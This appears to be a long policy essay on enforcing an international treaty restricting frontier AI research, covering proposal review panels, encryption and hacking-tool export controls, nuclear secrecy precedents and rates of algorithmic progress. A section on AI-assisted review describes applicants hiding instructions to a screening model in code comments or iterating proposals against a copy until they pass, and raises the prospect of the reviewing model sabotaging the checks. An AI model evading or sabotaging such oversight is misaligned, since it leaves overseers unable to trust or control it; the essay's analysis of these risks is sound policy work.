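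Even small groups leak information. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reports that hints of Anthropic's lattice results appeared before they came out, in vague posts by employees and in claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings. These leaks did little harm because the attack was impractical and publication was days or weeks away, but a panel might have to keep a working method secret for years.

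AI companies handled the weaknesses in existing encryption more cautiously. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had found them separately, reported them promptly to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), Reuters soon reported that the National Security Agency might require security clearances for such work and a first look at the findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their own work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) notes that the report about the planned rules relies on two people familiar with the matter.

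If the rules go ahead, they will be a form of pre-publication review by one government. A treaty panel could not easily copy the clearances, because no clearance satisfies both Washington and Beijing. It would have to rely on smaller measures, such as reading code only at the laboratory and telling each reviewer only what the case required. The drafters could also let both governments see the outcome of every case, but see the method only when one of them challenged the ruling. Neither government would like this limit, but each might prefer it to giving its own companies' ideas to the other.

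The objection is much weaker for research that the authors plan to publish anyway. Without a review, the university group would publish its method for anyone to read, so telling five reviewers and two governments first is a clear improvement. The objection is strongest for a company that would otherwise have kept the method to itself.

Critics of disclosure tend to overlook that proposals would partly replace the papers the treaty body could no longer read once it had banned their publication. A panel could also ask about failures. CIRG urged AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Similar reports from AI researchers would help the technical body decide when to lower a compute threshold.

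### Too many proposals

A panel might face far more proposals than people alone could write. Scher thinks AI systems will probably do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect. A model that designs experiments can also describe them, so even a small laboratory could submit many plausible plans that no one there had thought hard about.

A panel that received twice as many proposals as expected would quickly start missing its deadlines. If it can review 200 proposals a year and receives 400, 200 will be waiting at the end of the first year, and a new applicant will wait a year instead of two weeks. If five people spend two days on each proposal, 200 proposals take 2,000 working days, or about ten full-time jobs, and 400 take twenty. Governments could pay for twenty reviewers, but they would struggle to find that many people who knew the methods,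 had no stake in the outcome and wanted to make a career of reviewing other people's proposals.

A treaty might also reduce the number of proposals, because most people avoid research that could send them to prison. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. But researchers in neighbouring fields would have more reason to ask whether their own work was allowed, so the panel might hear less from former AI companies and more from people like the doctors at the heart laboratory.

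A limit on the number of proposals per group would discourage people from submitting every idea a model generated. But high-risk groups would have to register their plans before starting work, so a strict limit would also limit how much lawful research they could do. A short interview might work better, since an applicant who cannot explain an experiment probably should not run it.

### Letting AI do some of the reviewing

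If AI generates more proposals, an obvious response is to use AI to review them. Scher suggests using it to screen plans, results and all the code at high-risk organisations. The AI could report only what mattered for the treaty, such as the presence of a new training algorithm, without showing the code to a foreign inspector. This would help protect secrets as well as handle the volume of proposals. Scher also thinks automated review could be much faster than the ethics boards and drug regulators that now approve research on people.

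Finding a new algorithm in finished code is probably easier than judging an experiment that nobody has run. The panel might use a model built for research to judge a plan. Scher notes that the leading AI companies are working to automate the jobs of their own engineers and researchers, though people remain important in the process.

Choosing experiments and reviewing proposals both require some idea of which methods are likely to work. So a model that did research well could perhaps help the panel judge whether the university group's saving was plausible, or suggest a small experiment to check it. But a model doing research can use the result of one experiment to choose the next, while a reviewer of a plan has no results yet. The reviewer must also guess what strangers will do with the method, and skill at designing experiments may not help much with that.

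Applicants would try to fool the reviewing model. They might disguise a new training algorithm as routine maintenance, or hide instructions to the model in a code comment. If they had a copy of the model, they could test and rewrite a proposal until it passed, then submit it. Scher worries about this kind of manipulation, and also that the reviewing model might itself try to sabotage the checks.

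The panel might not notice if applicants learned to get dangerous plans past the screening program. Suppose the panel receives 2,000 plans a year, 20 of them dangerous, and the program flags 19 of those and a tenth of the harmless ones. The panel hears 217 cases and misses one dangerous project. If applicants then learn to get half of the dangerous plans past the program, the panel misses ten, but its caseload only falls to 208. Checking a random twentieth of the cleared plans would, on average, find one of the missed projects every two years. The staff would learn more by writing dangerous proposals of their own, submitting them in secret and counting how many the program caught.

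Bias would be harder to measure. The most capable models come from the companies whose work the panel would review, and a model might favour methods like those used to train it, even if nobody intended this. China would be unlikely to trust an American model to screen Chinese proposals, and the United States would be unlikely to trust a Chinese model to screen American ones. The technical body could use one model from each country and send a proposal to the panel if either model flagged it. If the two erred independently, this would catch more dangerous proposals but nearly double the number of false alarms, from 198 to about 376. If both were trained on much the same data, they would also tend to miss the same dangerous proposals.

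CIRG used AI in a narrower way. Its members had models help optimise Anthropic's attack and estimate its cost, a question with a definite answer, and then reached their own conclusions. A treaty panel could divide the work similarly. The program would clear plainly harmless plans and estimate savings in compute, while people would decide the rest and sign the ruling.

Even this would be awkward for the treaty body, because Scher also wants to stop the development and spread of models that can do AI research, and perhaps to allow AI chips to run only approved models. A model that can judge the university group's experiment well can probably design a better one, so the technical body would have to keep such a model for its own use and guard it as closely as any method in its files.

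## The view that research should not need outside approval

Some people would object to a review panel even if it answered within two weeks and rarely made a mistake. They think nobody should need an official's permission to investigate a question or tell others the answer. Few of them hold this without exception, and most accept safety rules like those biologists drew up for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975. But they see a large difference between telling scientists to work carefully and telling them what they may find out.

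Opponents of outside approval also argue that wrongful refusals would harm the public. If a panel approves a project that does damage, people may talk about it for years. But if it wrongly refuses the heart laboratory, some patients will die of a condition that a model might have caught, and nobody will know who they were. Reviewers who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to refuse too much.

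Vague rules also deter researchers who never apply for approval. If the law forbids research that would "materially" advance AI, a doctoral student may choose another subject rather than risk prison by misjudging what that word covers. Careful people are the most likely to do this, and they are the researchers a treaty body would most like to keep in the field.

Critics also fear that governments would misuse the power. Officials would learn from a panel's files what the leading laboratories planned. A government could delay a foreign competitor's proposal, or call a study restricted because it embarrassed the police. Scher's list of ways to verify a research ban includes polygraph tests, sting operations, monitoring software on researchers' work computers and automated scanning of what people ask AI models. He warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use such measures for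 political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### Encryption as a munition

American export law once put encryption software in the same category as tanks and missiles. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a code that is very hard to reverse. He thought the distinction absurd, and wrote Snuffle, a program that could turn such a function into an encryption system with less than four printed pages of source code.

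Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his work on encryption. The department replied that he needed one for his program, for a set of instructions in English and even for his academic paper, according to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), an opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department said it did not restrict the paper after all.

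In December 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which still required a licence for every country except Canada. Source code could be exported freely in a printed book, but exporting it on a floppy disk required a licence.

The new rules also show how officials can use a power of approval to pursue a different aim. The administration wanted companies to sell encryption that officials with legal authority could unlock without the user's knowledge. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) gave such products favourable treatment. For two years, it also let companies export moderately strong encryption without this feature, but only if they submitted a satisfactory plan to develop or market products that had it. Officials checked each company's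 progress every six months before renewing its permission. A treaty panel could put similar pressure on an AI company by approving the company's experiments more readily if the company gave a government access to its models.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking) because it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. The only test was whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the result. The judges found evidence that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming future license applications.

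The majority called its holding narrow. It did not hold that all software was speech, and it gave no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge argued that most people export encryption code to use it, not to discuss it. He thought Bernstein could challenge how the rules applied to his own work, but not the rules as a whole.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) is not settled law, though people often cite it that way. On 30 September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. Bernstein reported in a press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), that a government lawyer had told the trial court in October 2002 that officials would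 not enforce several parts of the newer rules. The court then dismissed the case without deciding whether those rules were constitutional.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that national security can outweigh this protection, and that the evidence did not settle whether it did here. The court left the rules in place and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the amended version.

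The amendment, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January. It let people publish freely available source code online without review if they emailed the bureau the code or its web address, a step the bureau expected to take five minutes. Companies could sell other encryption products to non-government buyers 30 days after filing a complete request, unless officials told them otherwise. The amendment kept restrictions on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. No final court judgment required these changes. Bernstein's victories probably helped, but so did pressure from companies that wanted to sell secure products abroad.

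### A control on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a closer comparison to a treaty body. Through it, about forty countries agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods that should need an export licence, though the agreement is not legally binding. Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the list in 2013, after activists showed that repressive governments were using Western products to spy on dissidents (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

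The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracted or altered data or changed a program's normal path so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. The members controlled the tools for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, apparently so that researchers could still exchange samples of malicious programs.

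Security researchers replied that harmless programs work the same way. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that changes the execution path of other programs so that engineers can repair or monitor them. They also expected the control to cover tools that generate attacks automatically, which researchers use to identify the flaws that most need fixing. They argued that slower progress would protect established companies from smaller competitors.

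One proposal was to control software that sends data out of a computer without permission, since surveillance can hardly work without that step. Drafters of an AI treaty would find this approach hard to copy, because spying software does its harm by sending the data, while a new training method does no harm until somebody uses it to build a dangerous model.

The control soon affected real work. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a Tokyo hacking contest because licences were complex to get under Japan's version of the rules, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*. Such contests pay people to find flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

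The American version, proposed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have gone further. It would have required licences for exports to every country but Canada, and officials would have refused some by default, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Pardon the “Intrusion”* (2015). According to Hinck, researchers could have needed a licence to send an attack program to a foreign colleague. Because Wassenaar controls generally exempt software that is already public, the burden would have fallen on researchers who privately warned a foreign company of a flaw so that it could be repaired before criminals heard of it. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal after many objections.

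Changing the international wording took longer. In a March 2016 briefing, Maurer (2016) quoted a letter in which the American commerce secretary proposed dropping the control on technology for developing intrusion software. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did not agree to that in December 2016, although Dechert's *Update of EU Export Control List* (2016) lists a clarification of the intrusion controls among that year's changes. In December 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, listed in the Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017). Katie Moussouris, who had worked on the rewrite, told CyberScoop that researchers doing such work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence.

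The correction took four years, and by then every member except the United States had put the original control into its national rules, according to a participant in the talks writing in The Hill. Much of the evidence of harm consists of predictions by the control's opponents, so the actual harm is hard to judge. But the control did not do what its drafters had hoped. Hinck notes that reports continued of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators.

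### Why secrecy was easier for nuclear weapons

Supporters of restriction have a better precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, whose limits on new weapons data apply even to people outside government. A physicist who works out a bomb design on her own may not publish it. Scher also cites the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government stop patent applications from being published if they bear on national security.

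Courts have had little chance to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act's rule is constitutional. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked publication. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine then ran the article, and no higher court ruled on the question.

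The Ninth Circuit cited that case when it described an exception for publications that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The university group's plan to save a third of the compute would hardly meet that test, though a method that let anyone train a dangerous model at home might.

Several things made nuclear secrecy practical. Officials could recognise many of the sensitive facts, such as the exact mass of plutonium a bomb needs. Most people who knew those facts worked for governments or under contract to them. Anyone who obtained a design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes large plants to produce. Even so, the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb in 1949, three years after the Act became law.

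AI has fewer of these advantages. Most people who know the best training methods work for private companies, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. Officials would also struggle to recognise a dangerous method, since it may look just like a useful one.

Chips play a role similar to that of plutonium, because someone who learns a secret method still needs hardware to use it. But a leaked training method can reduce the number of chips a dangerous model requires, whereas a leaked bomb design does not remove the need for uranium plants. Leaks might therefore weaken physical controls more in AI than in nuclear weapons, and they would also be more likely.

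### The reply from supporters of restriction

Scher and colleagues accept much of the case against their proposed agreement. They write that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", but make an exception for superintelligence because they think it could cause human extinction. They admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, although they expect the current AI race to create more.

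The restrictions are worded narrowly to limit the damage they do. This protects most scientists, but the wording relies on vague terms that would frighten the doctoral student, and the restrictions might cover more research as the technical body changed its definitions.

The history of encryption is also a weaker argument against a treaty than it appears. American export controls could not stop foreigners from writing similar programs, and the Bureau of Export Administration stated in 1996 that it would apply the controls even if comparable products were available abroad. A treaty that both leading AI powers obeyed would leave fewer people free to do the forbidden work elsewhere. If the fears about superintelligence are right, a mistaken approval could also do far more harm than the spread of encryption did to governments' intelligence gathering.

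A critic might accept limits on large training runs but reject any review of research. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction. A law that requires building permits poses little danger to free speech, even if an official could misuse it against a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, whereas a licence for what scientists publish gives officials constant opportunities for such misuse. A limit on large training runs is much more like the building permit.

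Scher replies that controlling compute alone would fail, because AI also advances through better algorithms and data. The draft's estimate of progress supports him. At that rate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to almost nothing within a few years. If the treaty left research alone, inspectors might then have to check ordinary people's computers to keep it working, and many defenders of free inquiry would dislike those inspections even more than a review panel. This is probably the best argument for restricting research, but it depends on the restrictions slowing progress substantially, and nobody knows whether they would.

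Scher also observes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring people. The objection from free inquiry may therefore weaken as AI does more of the research. But scanning a model's work for restricted research also means scanning the requests of its users, many of whom are not doing AI research.

### Whether quick answers would help

Junger's experience suggests that a panel that answers questions quickly could make a vague law less frightening but also bring more people under official control. According to the Sixth Circuit, officials took 22 days to answer the applications he filed in June 1997. They told him that the rules covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled software. He now knew what the rules covered, but he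 still couldn't post the programs, and he never applied for a licence. Bernstein was at first worse off for asking, because officials told him that the rules covered a paper they later admitted he could publish.

Much depends on whether asking the panel for a ruling is optional or compulsory. Suppose 100 harmless projects lie near the boundary, and a panel requiring four votes out of five wrongly refuses 26 per cent of the harmless projects it reviews, as in the earlier example. If researchers could not ask for a ruling, the vague wording would lead some groups to abandon their projects.

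| Groups that would give up without a panel | Harmless projects lost if asking is voluntary | Harmless projects lost if all must ask |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | About 10 | 26 |
| 15 | About 4 | 26 |

If asking for a ruling is voluntary, only the worried groups ask, and about three quarters of them get permission. Compulsory review also helps if the law's vague wording would otherwise frighten 40 groups, but if it would frighten only 15, compulsory review does more harm than the wording. Nobody has measured how many researchers an AI treaty would frighten.

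If groups can choose whether to ask for a ruling, a confident group with a dangerous project won't ask, which is why Scher wants high-risk groups to register. A voluntary system might also become compulsory in practice if universities and funders refused to support any project without a ruling.

Compulsory review would have to survive challenges in American courts, where a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The Ninth Circuit asked whether officials had a short, fixed deadline and whether a disappointed applicant could quickly get a decision from a judge. The draft's article on research provides for neither. A fourteen-day deadline would help meet the first requirement, but review by a second panel of experts would not meet the second, because the panel is not a court. An American judge who overturned a refusal would be overruling an international body in which China had a veto.

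Courts would probably tolerate limits on experiments more readily than limits on papers, because publishing is much more clearly speech. This is awkward for a panel that is lenient when researchers register a plan and strict when they want to publish, because it would be strictest where American researchers have the most legal protection.

For less worrying work, the treaty body could borrow from the encryption rule of 2000 and ask researchers only to send a notice when they publish. It would learn about new methods, and the doctoral student would not have to wait for permission. But a notice would come too late for a method that is dangerous once others can read about it, so the body would still have to decide which groups must wait.

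## How quickly AI research would make the rules obsolete

How often a treaty body would have to correct its limits depends mostly on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Scher and colleagues put the fall at a factor of 3 a year, based on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year.

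### Estimates from 2 to 60

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes two estimates from 2025 that are close to that. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4. Gundlach and colleagues calculated about 3 from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, since a statistical study of published models, an executive's guess and a calculation from prices do not measure the same thing.

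An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a slower rate. Patel and Han took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

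That is probably too low for the largest models. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, a thousandth of the draft's monitoring threshold, and had no access to companies' secret methods. They also think that better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, an effect they couldn't measure with small models. But their result is awkward for anyone drafting a ban on research, because most of the measured gain came from work like the university group's project. That project, a better way of choosing training data, looks more like routine maintenance than a breakthrough.

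At the other extreme, Barnett cites a December 2025 post by Scher that puts the factor as high as 60. Scher was estimating catch-up progress, which is how much less compute it takes to match what earlier models could do. Developers catching up can copy ideas and train on the earlier model's answers, so 60 may be too high for a capability that nobody has reached yet. Scher's estimate would matter more if governments signed a treaty only after someone had built a dangerous model.

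### How far the limits would have to fall

The formula for how long a safety margin lasts works for any limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a limit becomes k times too loose after ln k ÷ ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If g is 3, the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to come down to 10^22 after ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or 4.2 years, to hold capability constant. The limit of sixteen H100 chips on unmonitored clusters would have to fall below one chip after ln 16 ÷ ln 3, or 2.5 years.

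| Yearly factor | Origin | Ceiling must fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP after | Cluster limit must fall below one chip after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Experiment by Patel and Han | 7.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 3 | The draft agreement | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 | Amodei's guess | 3.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 | A round number for illustration | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 60 | Highest estimate that Barnett cites | 1.1 years | 8 months |

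The cluster limit is a more urgent problem than the ceiling at every rate of progress. A treaty body can keep lowering the ceiling, but once the cluster limit falls below one chip, the body has to regulate individual chips.

The monitoring threshold would have to fall too. If the ceiling came down to 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring now starts, monitoring would have to start at about 10^20 to keep the same gap. A single H100 would pass 10^20 FLOP in little more than a day, by the draft's figures for chip speed, so inspectors would be supervising experiments that a student could run over a weekend.

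### Sudden jumps

A committee can plan for steady progress, but not for a jump like the transformer, which Ho's 2024 study estimates cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2. A limit with a tenfold safety margin before such a discovery would have a margin of only 1.4 afterwards, and ordinary progress at a factor of 3 a year would use that up in less than four months. The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-year procedure would then be too slow, even if the long-run average stayed at 3.

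A new method takes time to spread, so the margin would not disappear at once. But inspectors who watch for large training runs might get no warning of the method. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, far below the draft's threshold for monitoring. The researchers ran them on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

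These figures come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which Barnett published in July 2025. He listed 36 innovations that the developers of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the compute used in its experiments and work out the capacity of the hardware. About half used hardware with no more capacity than eight H100s, which is the figure Scher cites, and the draft lets anyone keep twice that many chips unmonitored. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

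A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation. They were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers can check that the answers match without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading the training of a large model over many chips, needed a negligible number of operations but the equivalent of about fifty H100s. A limit on chips would therefore block some discoveries that a limit on FLOP would allow.

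Barnett's method probably underestimates the compute that research used, because he counted only the experiments in published papers. He left out failed attempts, later tests on bigger models and work that companies didn't publish. On the other hand, researchers who had only eight chips would probably learn to waste less compute. The compute used for a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need around a thousand H100s, and limits on hardware would slow research much more than they would have in the past.

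A public contest suggests that small machines are still enough for considerable progress. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard fastest on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they cut the time 31-fold, or about 6.5-fold a year, according to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, which summarises an analysis by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. AI agents set four of the records. Techniques that suit one small model may not work on large ones, so 6.5 is a poor estimate for the frontier, but every record was set on hardware that the draft would leave unmonitored.

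### What a count of training compute leaves out

A developer can also make a model more dangerous in ways that a limit on pretraining would not cover. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, but scored 127 and 149 respectively on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would cover some of this training, but developers have usually needed much less compute for it than for pretraining.

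Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which improves its answers without adding to its training compute. Barnett thinks that if this made models dangerous, governments might have to monitor their use, though monitoring would be manageable if dangerous use required a large cluster.

Distributed training is another way around the cluster limit. A company training on scattered computers would use at least as many operations as anyone else, but it could keep each site under sixteen chips. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data. Neither measure would help if someone found a way to train a dangerous model on one small cluster.

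### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures made OpenAI's recent progress look very fast. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times the earlier rate.

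The seven cannot replace the 3 in the formula, so the numbers in the table should not be shortened. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when its methods improve, and a chart of loss against release dates does not separate the two.

It is also unclear whether anything new happened in OpenAI's research. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary research at once with much more compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. He also reports a suspicion, which he doubts, that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

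Two general capability indices show no matching break in 2026. In December, METR researchers hypothesized that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

If gw is right, forecasters benefit more than a treaty body does, because two years of ordinary research arriving all at once would use up a safety margin as quickly as a breakthrough like the transformer.

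### When AI does the research

All these estimates could become outdated if AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

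If AI leads a quarter of the work, we can't infer from that share how much faster research goes, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress.

METR tried to measure the overall effect from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about four fifths of the speedup to AI, which contributed mostly by helping human researchers.

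The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, has a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same technique had reached Anthropic later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the claim of a speed-up in 2024, when the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster.

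The disagreement matters for a treaty because the two explanations imply different rates of future progress. If reinforcement learning caused the speedup, each company speeds up once and then progresses at a faster but steady rate. If AI assistance caused it, better models make research faster, which produces better models, and the yearly factor keeps rising. If the doubling applied to savings in compute, which METR did not measure, a factor of 3 a year would become 9, and the cluster limit would have to fall below one chip within fifteen months.

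A treaty body would struggle to find out which was happening. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, but a treaty body without stronger rights of access would be setting its limits with a formula whose most important number developers kept secret.

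### Which rules would last longest

A list of named methods would probably become obsolete fastest, since one new approach can fall outside the whole list. A duty to declare AI chips would become obsolete slowly, because better algorithms don't change where the chips are. How long it stays useful depends on who can make the chips, and only a few factories can make advanced ones. Barnett urges governments to keep that number small, for instance with export controls on chip-making equipment. He thinks a way to make AI chips without huge factories is unlikely soon, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. The draft also sets its cluster limit in H100 equivalents, so faster chips don't weaken that limit, although better algorithms do.

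A limit on pretraining loss would avoid some of the drift. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that contained OpenAI's figures, proposes loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Each company would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If a new method reached that loss with a tenth of the compute, a model trained that way would still hit the limit, and nobody would have to vote on a new number.

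But a limit on loss would become outdated in other ways. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that companies held back in pretraining would push harder on reinforcement learning or spend the time finding better training methods. Mowshowitz adds that loss is hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into units differently and train on different data. Inspectors also can't measure the loss of a model that nobody has declared.

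A treaty body could also lower a compute limit automatically, for example by a factor of 3 every year unless the parties voted to stop it. If methods improved tenfold a year, the limit would still become looser in effect, but by a factor of only 3.3 a year, and a tenfold margin would last almost two years instead of one. If methods improved by a factor of only 1.9 a year, the limit would tighten faster than it needed to, which would give companies a good reason to show the body their evidence, whereas a fixed limit gives them reason to keep quiet. A schedule cannot handle a sudden jump in efficiency, so the body would still need emergency powers like the draft's thirty-day clause.

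### Whether a halt would slow the drift

The rates in the table are for a field in which research is legal, well paid and mostly unrestricted. If a ban cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its current level, as Scher guesses, and progress fell in proportion, a tenfold margin that now lasts about two years would last at least twenty.

Progress would probably fall by less, because researchers get in each other's way and the remaining ones would choose the most promising ideas. If five times the research labour only doubles progress, as the Redwood guess has it, then a tenth of the labour would leave roughly 37 per cent of progress, and a hundredth would leave roughly 14 per cent. The yearly factor would fall from 3 to about 1.5 or 1.2, and a tenfold margin would last between five and a half and fifteen years. This estimate applies a guess about faster researchers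 to fewer researchers, and it ignores the effect of restricting chips, so the true figure could be well outside that range. But almost any of these periods would give a committee enough time.

A halt would take time to have its full effect, because laboratories would already know methods that nobody had combined or tried on a large model, and the papers describing many of them would still be online. If OpenAI could build up two years of unused improvements without meaning to, a halted field could start with a similar stock. The safety margin should therefore be widest when the treaty begins.

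AI models may be harder to restrain than their developers are. The draft lets people keep using the models that exist when it takes effect, and these can already do some AI research. Once models can do this research alone, inspectors will have to watch them as well as researchers. Barnett considers watching models much harder than restricting training. A model that takes 10,000 chips or more to train may need only a few to run.

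Barnett's August 2026 paper also sorts setbacks by whether governments could undo them. Governments could become willing to accept inspections again, and they could round up hidden chips, though with difficulty. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot unlearn a method. He takes the same view of training a dangerous model, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, and the best open models fit in about a terabyte of storage.

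He thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months, though he doesn't say which ones. Nobody can tell in advance how many untracked chips or better algorithms would be too many, so he recommends that governments start tracking chips and keep chip-making concentrated before they decide whether to halt anything. Waiting has a drawback even if they eventually sign a good treaty. At a factor of 3 a year, after two more years of negotiation the same sixteen chips could do what 144 can do today.

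## How quickly treaty bodies have changed their rules

If methods improve threefold a year, a compute threshold with a tenfold safety margin lasts about two years. Treaties on the ozone layer, chemical weapons, drugs, doping and shipping have also had to follow changing science or technology, and their histories show how long states took to correct the rules. Strictly, a rule lag begins with the technical change, but that date can be unknown, as it is for the first time a Soviet chemist made a new nerve agent. It is more practical to count from the first event or report that exposed the gap, though this makes most of the lags look shorter than they were.

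### Ozone: deeper cuts and new chemicals

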